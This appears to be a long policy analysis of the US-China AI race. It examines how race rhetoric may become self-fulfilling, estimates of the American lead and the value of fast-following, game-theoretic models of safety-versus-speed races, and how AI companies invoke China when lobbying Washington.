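The belief that China is racing to AGI could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, not yet true but made true by people acting on it. American officials who believe it would cut off China's supply of chips. Chinese officials would conclude that America meant to hold their country down, and would pour state resources into the most advanced models to prevent that. The Americans would then take this effort as proof that they had been right.

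Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that American concern about AI misuse in general narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern about China, which helped produce the chip controls of October 2022. China responded by developing its own processors. In August 2025 a commentary from UTS predicted a harder push for self-sufficiency after Beijing summoned Nvidia over an alleged security risk in its chips, which the company denied. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the result a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China would look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

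American rhetoric also reaches Chinese readers. In *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), Hu Xijin wrote that the US treasury secretary saw no tomorrow for America if China won, and that a former White House official had discussed in a think-tank report the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres. Hu is a polemicist and a poor guide to what the report recommends, but a Chinese reader could easily conclude from his column that the Americans were already racing. Similar suspicion extends to safety measures. The *Science and Technology Daily* column interpreted the restricted release of new American models as a way to keep other countries behind.

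Advocates of caution lose influence in both countries. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when Washington published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in Washington to call for cooperation, conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing".

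There is little public evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first. China's wish to make its own chips shows a fear of depending on other countries, which it would have even if it only wanted AI for factories and hospitals. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came before the American export controls. ChatGPT appeared a month after those controls, so a change in Chinese policy in 2023 could have been a response to either. American models that find security flaws would alarm a minister of state security even if no one in Washington talked about a race.

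Rendall and colleagues give a reason to still take the risk seriously. Governments cannot easily measure AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, so each side may overestimate the other's capabilities and intentions.

To show that American talk of a race caused a Chinese one, researchers would need to find decisions that Chinese officials justified by citing particular American statements or restrictions. A deadline for AGI in a national plan would be a sign of a race, as would an order pooling companies' chips for one large training run. Records of how officials argued for such a decision would be stronger evidence, because they could separate fear of American intentions from fear of American models. It would also help to know how the Chinese government responded after the United States relaxed its restrictions or American companies slowed down. If Chinese spending on the most advanced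 models continued unchanged, American race talk would explain little of it.

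## How large the American lead is and what slowing down would do to it

The fourth premise of the China argument is that Chinese companies would carry on if American ones held back. Even if they did, the United States would lose its lead only if the slowdown lasted long enough for them to catch up. How long that would take depends on how far behind they are now and how fast they could progress with fewer new American models to learn from.

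### Measuring a lead in months

When analysts put China seven months behind, they usually mean that today's best Chinese model performs about as well as the best American model of seven months ago. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, which has to be forecast. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects China to have an equally capable model ten months later, in February 2027, according to the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*. One of Zhipu's founders has promised such a model by the end of 2026.

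Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the world's best model as clearly better only if the open-weight model came out ahead less than 5 per cent of the time. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months.

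Irregular releases add noise to the measured gap. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scores 153.5. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind by the stricter rule on the day it came out, and the gap grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared.

A lead of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had matched an OpenAI model 3.4 months older, with 51 points on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis. But Anthropic's best model already had 60. By November, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 65 points to 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, although Artificial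 Analysis had changed its method since June.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, so it measures China's position only indirectly. When Epoch compared the two countries directly, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

Other estimates cover a single skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight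 because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The newsletter ChinaTalk uses Epoch's comparison of the two countries as a starting point to discuss how far behind China would be without fast-following. Fast-following means progressing more cheaply by learning from a leader's outputs, published methods and proven choices.

| Estimate | What it compares | American or closed-model lead |
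|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | American and Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | American and Chinese models, general ability | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 without fast-following |

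The lead also changes over time. AISI had measured a gap in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese developers seemed to be catching up. But AISI warned that they might not repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By October the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Most of the known errors make the American lead look too small. Open-weight models do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the LessWrong forum, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves for months, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to account for this. A few errors make the lead look too large. AISI made no special effort to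 get the most out of the open-weight models, and outside companies that host Chinese models may run them badly.

A lead of six to nine months fits most of this evidence. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used the same range to argue that "every month counts", but others could argue that it leaves room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Unless someone names a sufficient lead in advance, a larger lead will not settle whether to slow down.

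### The gap in computing power

ChinaTalk estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese laboratories, including what the Chinese rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* puts the national advantage at about five times, and Parrack's estimate is nine. The estimates differ partly because some count all of a country's chips and others count only those its best laboratories can use.

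The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates from past trends that the sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, so the lead in months grows with the number of doublings in the advantage. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months.

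By this rule, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. Giving up three quarters would shorten it by six and a half months. But if the true advantage is fivefold, computing power accounts for a lead of only seven or eight months. How much American companies could slow down therefore depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, which analysts dispute. New American limits on the chips that Chinese companies rent overseas may also raise that ratio. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months, according to a person familiar with the company whom Lin quotes in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

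### What fast-following is worth

Chinese models are about six or seven months behind, although computing power alone would put them 13 months behind. IFP thinks distillation accounts for the difference of about 6.5 months, as much as Chinese companies would gain from having four times as many chips. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, puts the American lead at three to six months and thinks it could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

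ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another, because distillation is only one way to follow. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and for environments in which models practise tasks, and the sellers often offer the same products to others months later for much less. Chinese companies can also skip experiments that failed elsewhere. A developer can follow without access to the leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

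The estimate of about six months is still shaky. ChinaTalk concedes that IFP had little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments with distilling R1. In one of them, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after training on 800,000 examples from a much stronger model. A small model can gain far more from a much stronger model than a nearly equal rival can. Beren (2026), *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, draws on experience at Zyphra, which distils models itself. He says developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what three Chinese companies had used Claude for and judged the impact "very mixed".

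Some of the progress credited to Chinese companies following American ones may be due to their own good engineering. ChinaTalk doubts this, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies. The shortage of chips is a reason to expect fewer discoveries in China, but it does not show how much those discoveries have narrowed the American lead.

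### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

In December, ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed its own. It chose two scenarios that seemed politically possible and potentially effective.

In the first case, the government limits what American compancan put into AI development, such as by capping their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the American lead, but probably not all of it. A large cut in American companies' chips can slow their progress by a smaller proportion, and Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to follow.

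In the second case, companies keep developing at full speed but test finished models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the real gap and perhaps widen it, since Chinese companies would have to wait for the models they learn from. It accepts that this would not be pacing. The unreleased models could still help their developers build the next ones, so delaying release gives little protection against recursive self-improvement, though it gives more against misuse by customers.

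The size of the American lead depends on how much Chinese companies need new American models to follow. Suppose an American company finishes and releases a model in January 2027, and a Chinese company that follows it closely matches it seven months later, in August. Without following it, the Chinese company would need 13 months, until February 2028, which is six months longer.

Now suppose the American company still finishes in January but doesn't release the model until July. If the whole benefit of following comes from new releases, the Chinese company doesn't match the model until February 2028. The public gap is still seven months, but the gap between finished models has grown to 13 months. If the benefit comes entirely from other sources, such as leaks, published research and older models, the Chinese company still matches it in August 2027, a month after the release.

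| Share of the benefit that depends on new releases | Chinese company matches the model | Time since American release | Time since American completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | February 2028 | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half | November 2027 | 4 months | 10 months |
| None | August 2027 | 1 month | 7 months |

If the American company instead slows its research and doesn't finish the model until July, the Chinese dates stay the same, but the Americans have no finished model in reserve. Their real lead is then between one and seven months. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such a slowdown would use up only part of the lead.

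The conclusion would not hold if the slowdown were much longer. A Chinese company working alone would still reach the January model by February 2028. If the Americans took an extra 12 months, they would be at most one month ahead, and after 13 they could be behind. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but on these figures even one year would use up nearly all of the lead in the best case, unless chip restrictions slowed China's progress or China held back too.

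American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning helps less in programming, where a customer can still see the code and each action the model takes. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow. But Chinese companies would no longer depend on American releases, so a slowdown would shorten the lead by closer to a month for every month it lasted. Supporters of pacing therefore cannot assume both a wider lead and a slowdown that holds China back as much as it would now.

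### Would Chinese companies hold back?

The fourth premise makes claims about both what Chinese companies would choose to do and what they could do. The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.AI are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. An American slowdown would give them a chance to win customers. Beijing showed no wish to stop them in its replies to Amodei.

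Beijing has slowed its own companies before, though, for reasons unrelated to American restraint. In 2023 Chinese developers delayed new models by three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk. The regulators were mostly worried about political content. The consultant Kendra Schaefer says in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that a major security incident could also change how Beijing treats open-weight releases. Chinese companies might therefore slow down after an accident at home, but there is little reason to expect them to do so at an American company's request.

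The claim about China's ability is weaker. Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it. The comparison overstates China's dependence, since Chinese developers can make progress alone. But even if they refused to slow down, they could still lose speed if American companies released fewer models. The premise is therefore probably right about Chinese intentions but too pessimistic about how much a slowdown of a few months would reduce the American lead.

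### A race in which safety costs speed

Even a country with room to slow down may not do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically why competitors neglect safety. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI.

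Suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.6. A rival with a capability of only 1.0 can win by choosing a safety level of 0.3, which gives it 0.7. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. That level is the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster, so the rival's win carries a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

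Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

If no team knows its own capability or any rival's, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But each of the *n* teams already has a 1/*n* chance of winning without the cut, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds danger. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

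One would expect better information to help, but it usually makes the outcome worse. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 |
| Their own capability only | 33 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 per cent |

A team that knows it is weak will cut safety, because it rarely wins otherwise and so has little to lose. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is far ahead can be careful, but one with a narrow lead has to cut safety until the runner-up gives up trying to overtake. The leader's safety level then equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The runner-up could overtake only by dropping its own safety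 to zero, which guarantees disaster.

This is close to Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. Under the formula, halving the enmity would also allow the leader twice as much safety with the same lead, an option Amodei gives less attention. Adding competitors reduces safety when nobody knows anyone's capability. In the same example, having five teams instead of two would raise the risk from zero to 60 per cent.

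More information can make the race in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model more dangerous, but when enmity and maximum capability are both low, a race in which every team's capability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own. They also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly decide how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they have no promises to keep. Publishing estimates of the lead might therefore intensify a race between rivals who have no agreement, but help rivals who have one.

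### A game with two players

A simpler game shows when restraint can last. Two developers each choose to slow down or to rush. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both rush, each gets 1. A developer that rushes alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Any rushing also brings a probability *p* of a disaster, which leaves both with 0. Each developer can therefore expect:

| Its choice | If the other slows | If the other rushes |
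|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4(1 − *p*) | 1 − *p* |

If the other developer rushes, rushing is better unless disaster is certain, because slowing earns nothing. If the other slows, rushing is better when 4(1 − *p*) is more than 3, which means *p* is below 1/4. Each developer then does better by rushing whatever the other does. With *p* at 0.1, both rush and expect 0.9 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies it as the situation supporters of racing have in mind, but rejects that picture, arguing that racing raises several risks at once and makes the other side more likely to race.

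When the risk *p* is above 1/4, mutual restraint becomes stable. At a *p* of 0.4, a developer that broke away from it would expect a payoff of 2.4 instead of 3. Mutual rushing is also stable, at 0.6 each, because a developer that slowed down alone would get nothing. The outcome therefore depends on what each developer expects the other to do. A developer should slow down only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the other will when *p* is 0.3, or at least 50 per cent sure when *p* is 0.4. Ways to check on a rival are thus most valuable when the risk is only a little above the threshold.

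In the game, disaster is no worse than losing, an assumption few people who fear human extinction would accept. Suppose instead that a disaster is worth −4 to both developers, and that each one that rushes adds a separate chance *p* of causing it. Mutual restraint then becomes stable when *p* reaches 1/8, and above 1/5 a developer does better by holding back even if the other rushes. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in their richer model, where low risk keeps a race going and high risk rules it out. Much of the disagreement about racing may reflect different guesses about *p*, which nobody can measure.

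Real developers can also change course when they see what a rival does, and they can slow down a little instead of choosing between two extremes. Neither the United States nor China is a single player, and people may not weigh the odds the way players in the game do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. If governments react the same way, a slowdown that lets a rival catch up could later make the country that slowed down reckless.

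The game also treats the two sides as equals, but the estimates put the United States ahead. If the United States could slow down for a few months and keep its lead, its payoff for slowing alone would be higher than 0. If that payoff were 2 in the absence of disaster, the United States would do better by slowing than by rushing, even if China rushed. A Chinese developer that relied on American releases also might not get the full 4 for rushing alone.

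## What companies ask of the US government and offer it

The estimates of America's lead may leave room for a slowdown of a few months, but until September 2026 companies mostly used the China argument for other purposes. They cited the rivalry when they asked Washington for relief from state laws, the right to train on copyrighted works, more electricity and easier government contracts, and when they offered their models to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

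### The 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for AI Action Plan ideas that would "enhance America's position as an AI powerhouse" and spare companies burdensome rules. It received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. The wording of the request gave every company a reason to present its wishes as ways to help the US compete. The submissions are therefore good evidence of what companies wanted but weaker evidence of how much they feared China.

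The table compares five of them. A dash means that PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* omits the subject from its summary of that company's main requests. Microsoft's remark about China comes from a blog post by its president, Brad Smith, which Fortune (2025) reported.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | There is a "global AI competition"; China's US patents are growing fast | DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons | Chinese open models could set the world's standard | Chinese companies may get advanced chips through a grey market |
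| State laws | Federal preemption for companies that join a voluntary scheme | Preemption of state laws on frontier models | – | Warns that differing state rules raise costs | – |
| Copyright and data | Training as fair use, for national security | Fair use and exceptions for text mining | – | An executive order declaring training fair use | Access to publicly funded data |
| Energy | New transmission lines, faster permits, public finance | Reform of permits and transmission | 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | – | A modern grid with more American-made parts |
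| Testing | Voluntary, through a single federal office | Standards drawn up with industry | Federal capacity to test American and foreign models | – | – |
| Procurement | Faster approval; custom models for classified work | Several suppliers; no special rules for AI | Wider federal use of AI | Open models wherever possible | More AI in defence and cybersecurity |

OpenAI (2025) relied most heavily on the rivalry and tied most of its requests to an advantage it thought China had. It argued that Washington should offer tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees because Beijing can direct money, energy and engineers where it likes. It said the federal government should override some state laws because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also argued that the United States should treat training on copyrighted works as fair use, the doctrine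 that permits some copying without the owner's consent, because Chinese developers are unlikely to respect copyright. Finally, it said American agencies should buy AI faster because China has ambitious targets for using it in its administration and armed forces.

OpenAI framed preemption as an exchange. Companies would voluntarily keep the Commerce Department informed about their models' risks and abilities, and could test the models at secure federal sites. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state laws on frontier model security, classified intelligence about threats, and an easier route to federal contracts. OpenAI justified the exchange by citing 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That number is a poor measure of the burden of state regulation, since most bills never become law and many don't concern frontier models.

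OpenAI made a bolder claim about copyright, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unrestricted data and American companies have no fair use. That would follow only if American companies had no other way to get the data. They could buy licences, which would cost money and take time but would not necessarily lose them the lead. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, by a columnist who disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, calls the claim absurd. More than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licences as every other industry does.

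Anthropic's entry in the copyright row is blank, but all five companies, including Anthropic, belonged to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that sent the White House a separate submission on the value of existing copyright law to innovation.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains the same requests for preemption and fair use, but China appears in neither passage. Google argued that differing state laws would slow development and that negotiating with copyright owners is slow and unpredictable. It also asked that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models, and opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets, as Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* notes. These requests evidently appeal to an AI company whether or not it cites competition with China.

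Three companies cited DeepSeek's R1, then two months old, in support of different policies. OpenAI said it showed that America's lead was narrowing and that copyright law must not get in the way. Meta argued against restricting open models because Chinese ones like R1 would fill the gap. Anthropic conceded that R1 had no abilities that directly threatened national security, but cited the model's answers about biological weapons as grounds for more government testing. Platformer points out that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for their policies before DeepSeek became well known.

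Some requests were aimed at American rivals. Google wanted agencies to rely less on "insecure legacy vendors" and to resist contracts that bundle products. The obvious target is Microsoft, which supplies much of the government's office software. OpenAI complained that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It suggested a fast track for suppliers, with criteria that could include being incorporated in America and having their own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. This might well save public money, but it would mostly move contracts from one American company to another.

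The request for energy follows from the China argument more directly than the others, because computing power is America's clearest advantage and chips are useless without electricity. The 50 gigawatts Anthropic requested would be about 4 per cent of the country's generating capacity, according to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025). The need for power still leaves open who should pay for it and which environmental reviews to skip. OpenAI suggested using a national security waiver to exempt some projects from review.

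### How the positions have moved

The White House published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. In Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of policy, called such plans vital to staying ahead of China. This agreement is weak evidence that the companies influenced the plan, because Trump had already made American dominance in AI official policy in January, before any company submitted its proposals.

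Since then OpenAI has moved furthest on oversight. In March 2025 it insisted that cooperation with the government be "purely voluntary". In October OpenAI (2025) was still asking mainly for electricity, arguing that America's lead depended on it. By September 2026 it was helping to plan the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which it had at first wanted a federal agency to supervise.

In a later policy paper, Google adds to its earlier requests by calling for federal rules on how chatbots treat minors, including a ban on gamified rewards and a required notice that the chatbot is not sentient. It still considers training on public data fair use, but now mentions ways of sharing value with creators. Both changes respond to domestic critics and have little to do with China.

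Anthropic asked in March 2025 for federal testing and tighter limits on chip sales. By July it was also asking for a single national standard requiring developers to report publicly on their safety tests. It has since gone much further, with Amodei calling for pacing and setting out principles for legislation.

Meta has changed its products more than its political positions. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, a retreat from the position it had defended in March, but in 2026 he still opposed new oversight. Microsoft has moved towards Meta's old position. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued that US leadership depends less on any single frontier model than on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector. Microsoft rents out computing power to run other companies' models as well as its own, so it can profit from such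 an ecosystem even if its own models are not the best.

### What studies of the rhetoric show

For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) read the transcripts of six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped short passages by theme and looked for ideas that industry witnesses used and senators repeated. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values and interests. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

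Some of the examples support the claim that senators picked up the industry's ideas. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but added that current systems could not. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

In other examples, the senator spoke before the executives. William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party. The executives Leach quotes on China and on America's lead appeared later, according to the study's list of witnesses. Coons could have heard the idea from a lobbyist, read it in a newspaper or thought of it himself. Leach shows that politicians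 and executives used the same language, but not that the politicians got it from the executives.

Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects faked media, also cited China in asking for lighter regulation. He warned the senators against copying China's state-driven approach, which he said involved too many rules, whereas OpenAI argued in its submission that China is a rival that benefits from American rules.

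A legal scholar at Peking University has examined whether deregulation would work even if the rivalry is real. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three assumptions:

1. Extra speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows companies down substantially.
3. The speed gained improves national security more than the lost oversight harms it.

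All three must hold, and Abiri rejects each of them. He disputes that a lead would last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is good evidence that particular abilities spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the lead disappears, because a country can lose each advantage within a year and keep finding new ones. Epoch AI still finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

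Abiri bases his argument about the effects of regulation partly on environmental law. He cites a research review which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, and argues that emission standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. The review is more persuasive than the two carmakers, which also had subsidies and good timing. But car companies plan their models years ahead, while a six-week delay can matter to an AI developer. The length of the delay depends on the rule, since publishing a safety framework takes little time but waiting for official approval before each release could take a great deal.

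His third objection is the strongest. Hackers and terrorists can use an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and a lead over China does not help a country that cannot control its own systems. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is a legal argument and does not measure how much companies' rhetoric changed any law.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces the idea of an AI arms race with China to the mid-2010s, before the current boom. It says companies and their allies used the idea to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Since about 2023, in its account, they have also used it to win public investment and other support. But Nvidia and Oracle lost customers when the government began to restrict sales abroad for the sake of the same race.

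The AI Now Institute also finds inconsistency in individual companies. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and 15 months later OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Anthropic first opposed the same bill, then told the governor that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. A company can consistently oppose a state bill while favouring federal law, but that position also lets it avoid regulation while no federal bill is close to passing. AI Now's account, which draws on press reports and public statements, shows that the argument about China is used repeatedly when companies face the threat of regulation. It does not count the times they faced that threat and nobody mentioned China.

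Texts like these can show who made an argument, when, and what request came with it. They can also show when a company keeps the same request but changes its justification, as OpenAI did with copyright. They cannot show whether the argument changed an official's decision, because the official may have already believed it or had other reasons. Researchers would need drafts of a bill from before and after meetings with companies, or cases in which similar legislators heard different arguments, to show that. Public texts also cannot show whether their authors believe the arguments they make.

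### The fight over state laws

Companies pressed for federal preemption of state AI laws, and Congress's votes on it are a useful test of the China argument's influence. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many Republicans who wanted to beat China also wanted their states to be able to protect children, musicians and consumers.

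The ban also went well beyond what the rivalry could justify. It covered state laws on many uses of AI, most of which do not affect how fast OpenAI can train a model. Google and OpenAI had asked for preemption mainly of laws on frontier models, which fits the argument better. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt an instrument". It shared the worry about a patchwork of state laws, but opposed stopping states from regulating AI if the federal government did nothing.

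Supporters of preemption tried again later in 2025 to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other officials to draft a national framework. The White House released the framework on 20 March 2026 with more than two dozen recommendations, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). In it, the White House asked Congress to limit the states' power to regulate AI. An executive order cannot replace the act of Congress that preemption requires, a requirement OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission.

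Meanwhile, California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a law on frontier models in December. Neither law gives much support to the claim that state laws will make America lose its lead. California's mainly requires the safety frameworks that the FMF's members already publish. The case for preemption would be stronger if several states imposed conflicting tests that a developer had to pass before release. Companies could reasonably ask Congress to prevent that, but a federal standard would prevent it just as well as a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

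### Political spending

The companies and their investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It wants one light national regulatory framework and opposes policies that it says would help China overtake the United States. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own committees, which focus on state elections.

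Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes preempting state AI laws unless Congress passes a strong federal standard. The group also wants tight limits on chip sales to China. Voters could therefore hear two well-funded campaigns argue that America must stay ahead of China but disagree about whether states should regulate less or keep their powers.

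These sums are large for a single issue. Leading the Future's first-year total is more than 40 times the FMF's annual revenue. But Congress had not passed preemption by March 2026, when the White House was still asking for it. Most of the spending was aimed at the November 2026 elections, whose winners do not take their seats until January 2027, so any effect on federal law is still to come. That effect will be hard to isolate, because groups like these often support candidates who were going to win anyway, and because legislators who have seen $100 million come into politics may become cautious even if no seats change hands.

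### Defence and intelligence work

In return, companies offer to work with the military, which several had limited for years. After its employees protested against a Pentagon project in 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. OpenAI's terms banned military use until January 2024.

In November 2024 Meta offered its Llama models to American defence and security agencies. Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (2024) describes this as a way to set American standards in "the global race for AI leadership". Meta was also responding to a report showing that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta could hardly prevent such use once it had published the weights. It did not mention the Chinese military's use of Llama in its submission to the White House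 four months later.

OpenAI wanted the government not only to buy existing products but also to pay for models trained on classified data, for tasks with no commercial market, such as analysing satellite images or classified nuclear work. These models would probably have to run on the agencies' own premises. OpenAI also asked for faster facility clearances, which companies need to do classified work and which can take a year or longer. Anthropic also listed wider use of AI in defence among its priorities for the plan.

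In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is little compared with the cost of a large data centre. The relationship probably matters more to the companies than the money, since officials are more likely to listen when a company that the armed forces depend on asks for electricity or relief from regulation.

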